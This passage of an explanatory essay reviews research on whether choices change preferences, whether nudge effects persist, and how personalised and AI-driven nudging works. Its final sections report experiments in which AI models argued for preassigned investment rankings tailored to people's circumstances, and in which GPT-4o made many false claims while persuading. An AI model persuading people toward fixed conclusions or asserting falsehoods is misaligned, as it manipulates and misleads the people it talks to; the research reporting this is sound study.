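One way to correct for the bias is to measure it in a control group that chooses last. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, did this with 123 people and 108 sweet snacks. The gap between ratings of chosen and rejected snacks grew by 5.0 points among people who made their choices after the first rating and before the second. It grew by 2.6 points among people who chose after both ratings. About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artefact, and choosing presumably caused the remaining 2.4 points.

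Another solution is to prevent the choice from reflecting any preference. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama describe, participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to read, but the screen showed strings of nonsense. Afterwards, they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not change. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports a similar experiment in which 20 people made blind choices between faces. Ratings of the chosen faces rose, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

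A third design, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, comes closer to a nudge. The experimenter takes two equally rated items and pairs one with something better and the other with something worse. Participants make real choices, but the pairing largely determines which of the two items they reject and which they choose. Izuma and Murayama object that the main analysis reintroduced some of the bias by dropping cases in which people chose unexpectedly. A second analysis kept every case and still found a significant effect, but it cannot show how large the effect is.

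Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the standard design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021). They found an average effect of 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained the result.

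This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the studies had only about 50 participants each on average, so selective publication remains a concern. A large preregistered experiment would be more reassuring than a statistical check for missing results. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2025) ran one online, with real stakes and risky choices, and found no support for the idea that merely choosing an option makes it more desirable. People may have less room to reinterpret a gamble than a holiday, but the result is a reason not to assume that the effect extends to every kind of choice.

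It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues reported traces of it three years later, but the difference from their control condition was significant immediately after the choice and not at three years. Izuma and Murayama also doubt that this control condition was adequate over such a long gap.

### Dissonance or refinement?

Lee and Daunizeau propose that people refine their valuations while they are deciding. If two snacks seem equally good, a person thinks harder about them and may notice, for example, that one would be too sweet to eat often. The valuations move apart until the person is confident enough to choose. Dissonance theory instead holds that valuations change after the choice, as a result of it.

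The two accounts make different predictions about confidence. If people are refining their valuations, ratings should spread most when people were initially unsure of them, and more spreading should go with more confidence in the choice. Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance theory predicts the opposite, since people should feel most uncomfortable when they were certain that the options were equal or when they doubt their choice. Their results fit both predictions of the refinement account. They acknowledge that nobody had previously derived the opposite predictions from dissonance theory, so its supporters might not accept them.

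Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested when the change happens. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose between 50 pairs and rate the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks in each pair while choosing. By the time people in these groups submitted their choices, the gap between the two snacks' ratings had already widened by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other, on a 100-point scale. In the final ratings, made immediately afterward, only about 2 points of that increase remained. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people may exaggerate the difference between options to decide, and that the exaggeration then fades.

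These results are hard to explain by a process that begins only after the choice. But participants might have decided silently before they moved the sliders, so dissonance could already have affected their ratings. The group with the larger spread could also indicate a choice only through the ratings, which gave them a reason to set the ratings clearly apart. Refinement also cannot easily explain the blind-choice experiments, because those participants had nothing to think about when they chose. Dissonance and refinement probably both contribute.

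It matters which process is responsible, because people who refine their valuations are mostly discovering their tastes, while people who talk themselves into liking what they picked are changing them.

### Choice blindness

In some experiments, researchers mislead people about what they chose. In the main experiment in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only a third of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that something had seemed strange. Researchers call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

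Participants later chose from the same pairs again. They repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, 57 percent when there had, and 44 percent when they had not noticed the swap. At the end, they rated every face separately on a 10-point scale. On average, they rated the originally chosen face 1.2 points higher than the other face without a swap and 0.2 points higher after one, so the swaps nearly eliminated the average preference without reversing it. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because the experimenters decided which choices to swap. A comparison that treats the outcome of each choice as randomly assigned gives an effect of *d* = 0.73 on the final ratings.

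The swap also gave people longer to look at the face they had rejected, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which some participants held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing that they had not chosen it. These people repeated their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for people whose photographs had been swapped. The difference was only just statistically significant, with 20 people in each group, but it suggests that believing they had chosen the face made people like it more.

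The effect on faces may be short-lived. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on computers in Singapore, and 25 participants rated the faces again about 16 days later. On the first day, swaps clearly narrowed the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected faces. By the second rating, the gap was practically the same with and without a swap.

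In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether political opinions are more resistant to change. They ran two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. People marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as moving control of schools from local to national government. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. They answered the same questions on paper later in the session and again about a week later.

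| | First experiment, same session | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, same session | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the false answer, all altered answers compared with unaltered ones (100-point scale) | 12.8 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Accepted alterations where the person's opinion was now on the opposite side | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
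| Unaltered answers where the person's opinion was now on the opposite side | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row is the fairest measure of the effect. The second is more striking, but it includes only the alterations that people accepted, and they tended to accept them on questions they had been less confident about. Comparing accepted with corrected answers therefore groups the data by the participants' own responses, much as the original free-choice experiment did.

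The same problem affects the paper's claim that giving reasons strengthens the change. Half of the participants had to explain their answers, and when they accepted an altered answer, their opinions shifted about 10 points further than those of participants who didn't have to explain. Across all altered answers, the difference was only about 3 points and was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who had to explain also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been easier to sway. Opinions also didn't shift noticeably further when people spent longer explaining an answer they had accepted.

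A shift that lasts a week is still impressive, but it may depend on a false belief. Participants thought they had already taken the opposite position, which gave them a reason to think they held it. Researchers could test this by telling participants about the trick and then asking for their opinions again. Strandberg and colleagues revealed it only after the final survey, so their experiments cannot show whether the new opinions would have lasted once participants knew the truth.

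Evidence on voting is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers before a Swedish general election so that the answers matched the opposite political camp. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and their voting intentions shifted. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried a similar method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change, so perhaps they sensed that something was wrong. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but it claims only a momentary effect.

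### From free choices to steered ones

A steered choice probably affects liking only if people feel that they made it. In the holiday experiment, ratings rose when people thought they had picked the destination and stayed the same when a computer had picked it. Autoplay may be closer to the computer's choice, since viewers who let the next clip start may not feel they chose it. The refinement account also predicts a weak effect here, because defaults often work by letting people skip the deliberation that would widen the gap between how much they value each option.

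Changing the order or selection of options could affect liking more than setting a default, because people still choose actively. The experiment that paired items with better or worse alternatives supports this, since participants' liking changed even though the experimenter had largely determined what they would pick. But none of these experiments compared keeping a default with making an active choice, so this difference is a reasonable guess at best.

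Free-choice experiments also deliberately use options that people like about equally. A change of 2 points in 100 could decide the next choice between two similar snacks, but it would not make someone who loves cake prefer fruit. Many small changes might add up if a feed steers someone's choices every day, but they cannot keep adding up at the rate seen in the laboratory. At 2 points a day, a person would go from hating something to loving it within 50 days. Lee and Holyoak also found that much of the change fades almost immediately, which is another reason to doubt that daily changes can be added together this way.

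The political experiments involve more important matters and larger shifts, but they rely on deceiving people about their own answers, which an ordinary nudge does not do. People were also more likely to correct an altered answer if they started with a strong opinion and were confident in it. Some preferences presumably cannot be changed this way. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, give the example of a death sentence, which no amount of dissonance would persuade anyone to choose. Even a real change of opinion about who should run schools may leave the values behind it unchanged, since someone can switch sides and still care just as much about equal access to education.

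## Do nudged people still choose differently when the nudge is gone?

As the canteen example showed, people may keep choosing differently after a nudge ends even if their preferences have not changed. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) used 38 field experiments with home energy reports to separate two possible reasons, changes to the home and changes in the resident. These reports are letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. The experiments ran between 2008 and 2013 with customers of 21 American energy providers, and households were chosen at random to receive the letters.

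### Savings that stay with the house

The reports stopped when a resident moved out, but the meter kept recording the home's electricity use. Suppose a family responds to the reports by turning off lights and sealing a draughty window. When they move out, the window stays sealed, but their habit of turning off lights goes with them. Brandon and colleagues therefore compared the electricity use of new residents in homes that had once received reports with that of new residents in homes that never had. None of the new residents received reports, so any remaining difference should come from the house.

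Nearly 140,000 homes changed hands in this way. Households that received reports used 2.1 percent less electricity than the control group before they moved, and their former homes still used 1.1 percent less afterward. About 52 percent of the saving therefore stayed with the house (95 percent interval roughly 26 to 78 percent). Brandon and colleagues attribute this part to equipment such as efficient light bulbs and weather stripping.

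This calculation assumes that the reports did not affect who moved out or who moved in, and that the equipment stayed behind. The reports probably did not affect who moved out, since people moved out of just under 8 percent of homes in both groups. They plausibly did not affect who moved in either, because American buyers rarely see a home's electricity bills. If some people took their light bulbs with them, the study would underestimate the role of equipment.

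Nobody recorded what people installed, but differences between homes support the explanation. Renters saved about as much as owners while the letters were arriving, but no detectable saving remained after they moved out. This fits because renters have less freedom to improve a property and less time to recover the cost. Homes with electric heating saved more than homes with gas heating, and most of the extra saving remained after the move, which also fits because sealing a window saves a lot of electricity only if electricity heats the room.

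The other 48 percent is the remainder, which Brandon and colleagues attribute to habit. But they measured it while the letters were still arriving, so it may include savings by people who cut back only because a letter had just reminded or embarrassed them. To find out whether residents had formed a habit, researchers would have to follow them to their new homes, which this study did not do. The size of the remainder also depends on the period chosen. The saving had already shrunk to 1.6 percent in the last six months before the move, and it was 1.2 percent in the first six months afterwards. By that comparison, only about a quarter of the saving disappeared when the residents moved out.

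Earlier research seemed to favour habit. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers had found that most of the reports' effect lasted for two years after the letters stopped, and that utilities' energy-efficiency programmes explained no more than 2 percent of it. However, people who stay in the same house also keep their equipment, so efficient equipment could still explain some of the lasting effect. The 2 percent figure could miss small purchases such as light bulbs, because few people would apply for a subsidy to buy one.

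Equipment might also explain why some nudges last longer than others. Brandon and colleagues collected earlier studies of nudges that compare people with their peers. One year after the nudge ended, an average of 65 percent of the effect remained for energy and water use, but only 4 percent for charitable giving, saving, voting and compliance with rules such as tax law. Households can buy devices that save water, but there is no equivalent purchase for voting. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the behaviours differ in other ways too and some of the one-year figures are projections from shorter studies. In one of the water studies, no significant saving remained after residents moved, although the sample was small. Whatever explains the difference, the 4 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that these nudges gave people a lasting wish to donate or vote.

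### Attention or habit?

With shower meters, researchers can look more closely at which effects of a nudge persist in the person. Byrne, Goette and colleagues (2023), in *How nudges create habits*, sent meters to 700 households in Melbourne and obtained usable data from 555. When feedback was on, the meter showed the litres used so far and a picture of a melting icecap. When it was off, the meter showed only the water temperature. After ten showers without feedback, some households received it for the rest of the trial, some never received it, and others received it in spells of 3 to 48 showers.

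Feedback cut water use by about 7 litres per shower, or 13 percent. The full reduction came immediately and held steady while the feedback continued. How long it lasted afterwards depended on how long the feedback had run. In the first 12 showers without feedback, average water use did not rise if the feedback had lasted 48 showers, but it rose by 6.9 litres, nearly the whole saving, if the feedback had lasted only three. Even after the longest period of feedback, use eventually returned to its old level.

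Byrne and colleagues used this pattern to compare two explanations. In a simplified form of their model, a person uses

*c* = (*a* + *γh* − *θp*) / *b*

litres of water. Here *a* is the basic appeal of water, *b* is how quickly that appeal falls with each extra litre, and *p* is the cost of a litre, including any guilt. The fraction of this cost that the person notices is *θ*. The term *h* is a stock of habit built up by past showers, and *γ* is how strongly that habit makes the person want more water now.

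Feedback makes people notice the full cost, so *θ* rises to 1 and water use drops. If habit matters, the shorter showers reduce *h*, and use should keep falling for some time. When the feedback stops, use should jump part of the way back and then climb slowly. The other explanation removes habit by setting *γ* to zero and lets attention change slowly. Suppose *p*/*b* is 14.6 litres and people normally notice half the cost. Feedback then saves 0.5 × 14.6 = 7.3 litres at once. If attention (*θ*) has fallen to 0.75 some weeks after the feedback stops, the person still saves 0.25 × 14.6 = 3.65 litres.

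The attention model predicted the data better than the habit model, even when Byrne and colleagues allowed habits to build up and fade at different speeds. This matters for preference change because in the habit model, short showers make people want less water, whereas in the attention model, people find a long shower as appealing as ever and are only more aware of the water it uses. However, the meter stayed in the shower after the feedback stopped, so it may have kept reminding people of the figures it used to show.

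Other nudges wear off even while they continue. In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) randomly divided 691 households near Kyoto into three groups. On very hot or cold weekdays, when electricity was scarce, one group received a message asking them to use less during three peak hours. Another group received a similar message and paid between 65 and 105 cents per kilowatt-hour during those hours, instead of about 25. The control group received neither the message nor the higher prices.

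Over the first three treatment days, the moral appeal cut peak use by 8 percent. The reduction fell to about 3 percent over the next three days and then to almost nothing. After a break of about three months, the same appeal again cut use by 8 percent, and the effect again wore off. Households seem to have tired of the message, since a lasting change of mind in either direction would have persisted through the break. The shower display may have avoided this problem because it gave people a new figure while they showered, whereas the Kyoto message repeated the same request a day in advance.

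Higher prices cut electricity use by about 15 percent on average, and the effect was fairly stable. In the three months after the higher prices ended, the households that had faced them still used less electricity at peak times than the control group, while the group that had received only moral appeals did not. A follow-up survey found no evidence that the households that had faced higher prices had bought more efficient appliances, but they reported using air conditioners, heaters and computers more economically. This is the better evidence for habit, although it relies partly on self-reports and the households had volunteered for the trial.

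The experiment does not show that nudges form habits, because a price rise this steep is not a nudge. Nor does it show that only money can form them. The price group changed its behaviour about five times as much as the moral group, so it had far more practice in saving electricity. A nudge that kept people saving at that rate might also form a habit. Even then, their preferences may not have changed, since someone who routinely switches off the air conditioner may enjoy a cool room as much as before.

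### The same choice a day later

Offering people the same choice again without the nudge comes closer to testing their preferences. *The Effects of Nudges* (Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse, 2021) reports three online experiments that did this. In the first two, participants chose between a 7-minute questionnaire and a 12-minute one that would help the researchers but paid nothing extra. The researchers preselected the longer one for half of the participants. The next day, everyone chose again with nothing preselected. The third experiment used ten hypothetical choices in an online supermarket, where the researchers preselected and enlarged one of the healthier products.

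| Experiment | Participants | Nudged option chosen on day one (nudge / control) | Same option chosen on day two, without the nudge (nudge / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire, first experiment | 1,077 | 57.2% / 50.9% | 51.4% / 45.6% |
| Longer questionnaire, second experiment | 1,036 | 64.3% / 55.5% | 62.5% / 53.2% |
| Healthier food | 969 | 29.4% / 22.7% | 25.5% / 23.5% |

The default had a small effect on the choice of questionnaire, but nearly all of it carried over to the next day. The carry-over was statistically significant only in the second experiment. In the first, it narrowly missed significance, and the researchers had recruited more people after finding the nudge's effect on day one too weak to detect. For food, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 2.0, which was not significant. The subject matter may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the food choices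 were hypothetical and involved more options.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suggest that people inferred from their first choice that they liked the longer questionnaire, as self-perception theory predicts. In the second experiment, people who chose it rated it more favourably (5.1 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the link between the two days' choices. But the researchers took no ratings before the first choice. People who already liked the idea of a longer questionnaire would have been more likely to choose it on both days, so the analysis has the same flaw as the early free-choice experiments.

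Random assignment allows a cleaner comparison, and on average the nudged and control groups had almost identical attitudes. The default could still have changed some people's attitudes. It moved only about 9 percent of people, so even if it had raised their ratings by the full 1.2 points, the group average would have risen by only about 0.1, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. People might also have repeated their first answer to be consistent, or learned that the longer questionnaire was less tedious than they had feared.

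There is less reason to expect a nudge to affect later choices of a different kind. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues review 11 earlier experiments in which the second choice differed from the first, such as giving money to another participant after giving to charity. In four of them, the default had no effect even on the first choice. In the other seven, the effect did not carry over to the second choice, and in one of these people compensated by choosing in the opposite direction. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues propose in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* that defaults weaken the usual influence of one choice on the next, because accepting a default is more passive than choosing. That fits the laboratory evidence that people come to like what they feel they have chosen.

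### Choosing more and using less

*Nudges Increase Choosing but Decrease Consuming* (Polman and Maglio, 2024) reports two experiments in which nudged people were more likely to choose an option but used it less than people who had chosen it without a nudge. *'Nudging' consumers is a common marketing tactic* (Lindzon, 2024) describes one of the experiments, in which people could take a free "Trivia Expert" or "Back to School" membership of a website that posted a fun fact every day. All the memberships were identical. Some participants had Trivia Expert preselected, while others saw a third option, "Trivia Expert for Kids", a decoy meant to make the adult version look better.

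People who chose Trivia Expert without a nudge logged in for about 14 days in a row before they stopped, compared with about 8 days for those who chose it after either nudge. In the other experiment, people chose a free air plant, and some were offered a middle option between an easy plant and a better but more demanding one. The plants were identical too. Both groups kept their plants at similar rates for about ten weeks, but over the following months people who had picked the middle option were more likely to let their plants die or throw them away.

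Part of the difference must arise because a default brings in people who would otherwise have chosen something else, and they may be less interested in trivia. But this is probably not the whole explanation. If half of the control group chose Trivia Expert and used it for 14 days, and the default raised that share to 70 percent, the average would fall only to 50 × 14 ÷ 70 = 10 days even if the extra people never logged in. To bring the average down to 8 days, the default would have to raise the share to 87.5 percent. Unless its effect was that large, people who would have picked the plan anyway also lost interest sooner when they were nudged, perhaps because they felt less committed to a choice that was not fully theirs.

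Either way, the nudge changed people's behaviour without changing their preferences to match. *Associate Professor Evan Polman's Nudges Research Featured in Harvard Business Review* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2024) mentions a similar 2012 result, in which people took fruit and vegetables that researchers had placed in view but rarely ate them.

### Twenty years in the same fund

Swedish pensions seem to be the strongest case of a nudge that lasts. Since 2000, Swedes have been able to choose funds for part of their public pension, and the money of those who don't choose goes into a default fund. In *When Nudges Are Forever*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) analysed the choices of all 7.3 million savers up to 2016 and concluded that the effects of nudging seemed to last "nearly two decades, if not forever".

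This persistence differs from that in the questionnaire experiments. A saver who does nothing stays in the same fund, so a single decision in 2000 can determine where the money is in 2016. Savers could switch, but nobody made them choose again. Those who stayed may be satisfied, or they may not have thought about the fund for years. The choice of almost 900 funds may also overwhelm savers and make the default more attractive, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*.

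According to Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel Prize winner Richard Thaler on Choice Architecture in Pension Systems*, the plan began with two nudges, one towards the default fund and one towards choosing for oneself. Most people who once opted out of the default now leave their chosen fund alone, even when they don't have to search for a better one themselves. A growing taste for the default fund cannot explain why these people stay put, but inertia explains their behaviour and that of savers in the default. A stricter test would be to make all savers choose again, as with the canteen's saved orders.

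### What persisted?

Effects lasted longest when people had to do nothing more after fitting a light bulb or joining a fund. When people had to act or choose again, the effects lasted for months at most. How long an effect lasts is therefore a poor guide to whether preferences have changed. The table sorts the main results by what most plausibly persisted.

| What persisted | Evidence | How long it lasted | Main uncertainty |
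|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | About half of the energy saving stayed with the house (Brandon and colleagues) | More than six months after the move | Nobody recorded the equipment |
| Surroundings | Swedish savers stayed in their funds (Cronqvist and colleagues) | Up to 16 years | Some savers may be satisfied with their fund |
| Habit | Households saved electricity after high prices ended (Ito and colleagues) | At least part of the following three months | The price rise was not a nudge |
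| Habit, mainly of attention | People used less water after shower feedback stopped (Byrne and colleagues) | Longer after longer feedback, but eventually gone | The meter may have acted as a reminder |
| Possibly attitude | People chose the longer questionnaire again (Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues) | Measured after one day | Consistency or learning could explain it |
| Nothing clear | Healthier food choices mostly returned to normal (Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues) | Measured after one day | A small effect may have remained |
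| Nothing | Moral appeals stopped saving electricity (Ito and colleagues) | Wore off within days of repeated use | The appeals worked again after a break |
| Nothing, or less interest | People used nudged memberships and plants less (Polman and Maglio) | Up to nine months | The nudges also changed who chose each option |

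## What does personalisation add to a nudge, and does it work better?

The nudges described so far treated everyone alike. The Swedish pension system offered all savers the same default fund, and the households near Kyoto received the same appeal until it stopped working. Software can choose a nudge for each person and change it after every response. A nudge chosen this way might suit the person better, as when a pension default matches a saver's income. It might also just influence the person more, as when a feed selects the thumbnails they are most likely to click.

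### Personalising the option or the method

A uniform nudge can do good on average and still harm some people. Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* describes research by Linda Thunström and colleagues in which a nudge led spendthrifts to spend less, which was good for them. It also led tightwads to spend less, although they were already spending too little.

*Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020) distinguishes two ways to avoid this problem. Choice personalisation changes the option that the nudge promotes. If a pension contribution of 6 percent is too much for John and too little for Susan, the designer can steer John towards 4 percent and Susan towards 8 percent. Delivery personalisation changes the method of nudging. Someone who procrastinates might get a default, while someone who cares about other people's opinions might get a message about what others do.

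Neither kind of personalisation needs much technology. In one American programme, a short computer script checked how far students had got with their financial aid applications and texted them to start, finish or prepare for the next stage. According to Behavioral Scientist, the messages contributed to higher university enrolment. The article's example of delivery personalisation is an experiment by Eyal Pe'er and colleagues, who used a questionnaire to identify people's decision-making styles and matched each person to a nudge towards stronger passwords. The matched nudges produced stronger passwords than unmatched ones. Both outcomes are behaviours, and neither shows that anyone came to care more about university or security.

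To personalise the contribution rate that a nudge suggests to Susan, a designer has to estimate what she wants or needs. Personalising the method only requires knowing what she responds to, so the method can keep getting more effective without anyone learning whether she wants the result. Her past choices are evidence of both, but earlier nudges may have shaped them. If she spent ten years at a company with a 4 percent default and never changed it, software that treats her record as her preference will suggest 4 percent again.

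### Hypernudges

Karen Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) illustrates hypernudges by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and never changes. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app calculates a new one from the car's position and the traffic. The driver is free to ignore both the hump and the route. Yeung attributes the difference to a continuous flow of data, which the software uses to adjust a person's options in response to what that person does and to trends among all its users. The company can also keep the data for other purposes.

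Yeung calls such nudges extremely powerful, but the article supports this with examples and legal and political theory and does not measure the nudges' effects. Its point about reach is easier to accept, because a single change to Facebook's feed can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

Mills (2022) replies in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, not a new type of nudge, so personalisation on its own does not make a hypernudge. The messages about financial aid were personal, but they changed only at set intervals and drew on a single fact about each student, whereas Google Maps reacts within seconds and draws on many sources of data.

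The clearest difference appears when someone declines a nudge. A driver who speeds over a hump is then left alone, as is someone who refuses to become an organ donor when applying for a driving licence. But someone who skips a recommended video immediately gets another recommendation, and this continues until they accept one or close the app. Mills calls the effort of refusing repeatedly the "burden of avoidance".

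People must be able to avoid a nudge easily, so it is doubtful whether an app's whole system for selecting videos counts as one. Each suggested video can meet the definition because skipping it takes a second, but avoiding the app's selection altogether may mean leaving a service that the person's friends use.

Mills also describes a burden of understanding. Suppose a platform let users decide how much a post's age, number of likes and similarity to earlier posts count towards its ranking. Users would still not know how the platform measures similarity, or how other people's behaviour affects what they see. In 2013, the engineering manager for Facebook's feed said the feed used up to 100,000 variables.

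### How the loop works

To see how a personalised nudging system learns, suppose a savings app can send a customer called Rory either a message about how much other customers save or a reminder of Rory's savings goal.

The app records whether Rory saved money after each message and uses this record to predict how likely each kind of message is to work next time. One simple estimate is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which gives an untried message a starting value of one half. If the message about other customers has worked three times out of four and the reminder once out of four, their estimates are (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67 and (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.33.

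The app therefore sends the message about other customers. This time Rory ignores it, so the app lowers the estimate to (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.57. That is still higher than 0.33, so the app sends the same message next time. Machine-learning researchers call the rule that picks the next message a policy. Here the policy is to send whichever message has the higher estimate.

While this policy keeps sending one message, it collects no new data on the other, which may now work better. A good system therefore sometimes sends the apparently weaker message as a test. Mills calls the resulting disadvantage to users the burden of experimentation. A real system would also start with estimates from similar customers instead of one half, and would take account of the time of day, Rory's bank balance and many other factors.

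Fixed nudges can wear off with repetition, and the loop could overcome this. The appeal near Kyoto worked again after a break, and a system that tracked responses could learn when to pause a message or replace it.

However, the estimates are weak evidence about Rory's preferences. Rory may respond more often because saving now seems more worthwhile, or because the message arrived on payday, caused some guilt or gave a false impression of what other people save. The app would record a success in each case.

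### The nudges in a ranked list

A recommender system goes through this loop with a whole list of items. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) collected 87 nudging mechanisms from earlier research and found that an ordinary list of recommendations contains 14 of them. The list puts some items first and hides others. It saves people the effort of searching, divides the options into groups or pages, and suggests alternatives. It often shows how many other people liked or bought an item, which adds a social norm. Titles, prices and labels draw attention to particular features.

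Several mechanisms described earlier therefore operate together, and the software can adjust many of them for each user. Hiding options may be the most important. Mills cites an estimate that Facebook showed a typical user about 300 of the roughly 1,500 posts available each day. The selection may be a nudge if users can still find the other 1,200, but Jesse and Jannach point out that if a system filters out options entirely, people are no longer free to choose them.

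It is harder to say how much each mechanism contributes. Jesse and Jannach found 11 user studies on nudges in recommender systems, and eight reported that at least one nudge affected behaviour. The studies were mostly small, and selective publication may have inflated this share, as it did in the wider literature. Results for the order of options were mixed. In one study, people favoured websites near the top of a list, but much less so when the same kind of results appeared in a grid. In another, reordering wireless networks did not make people choose safer ones. Using colour did, and combining the two worked best.

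### Does tailoring make persuasion stronger?

Psychological advertising popularised the idea that personalised messages are more effective. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that advertisements matched to people's inferred personalities increased clicks and purchases. But clicks and purchases are choices, and people can buy a product without coming to value it more.

Later results are mixed, according to the literature review in Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*. Across 57 studies, tailored printed health advice changed readers' behaviour more than general advice did. But political messages that AI models wrote for particular demographic groups were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In another study, personalised conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted two months. That was the effect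 of the whole conversation, so it does not show how much the personalisation contributed.

Rahman and colleagues tested two kinds of tailoring separately. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the information about them could support any order. Participants then discussed their rankings with an AI model and ranked the companies again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

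For half the participants, the model adapted its tone to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it connected every reply to their own circumstances, such as their job, income or household. It used the same company data for everyone.

Tailoring the argument to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. Adapting the tone raised it from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither kind of tailoring detectably changed how participants rated the AI's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or quality of advice. However, participants clearly noticed when the argument was about them and reported that the AI had influenced them more.

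The new rankings show a change in people's hypothetical choices, but it is less clear that their evaluations changed too. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. After the conversation, the difference between their ratings of the AI's top and bottom choices shifted in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 points without them. Tailoring had no detectable additional effect on this measure, but ratings varied so much between people that the true effect could still be nearly 10 points in either direction.

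Tailoring may therefore have tipped close decisions without changing the underlying evaluations much. It could also have changed people's beliefs, because age and income affect which investments suit a person, and an argument that mentions them can be informative even if it contains no new facts about the companies. Not all of the additional change was towards the AI's ranking. On a scale where the largest possible change was 4, tailoring increased the average change in rankings by 0.70, but movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.50.

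### How much does a personal profile add?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, so the experiments measured attitudes rather than choices.

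The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained the model on earlier conversations that included such details and demographic and political information, or used the same details to select its replies. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes to the models. The rows come from different comparisons, so the gains cannot be added together.

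| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 for leading models |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
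| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |

None of the three personalisation methods added more than one point of persuasion. The amount of information in the conversation mattered more. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

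Many of those claims were false. The researchers rated 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate when they told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. Being false does not seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing.

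These results suggest that the models changed attitudes largely by changing beliefs. Researchers could check this by correcting the false claims and asking people for their opinions again, as with the withdrawn lettuce warning.

The 0.43-point figure may also understate the effect of adapting to a person, because it measures only the benefit of giving the model a profile or training it on profiles. A model without a profile can still respond to what the person says in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of that advantage may come from answering each person's own objections, although people also spend longer on a conversation and read more claims.

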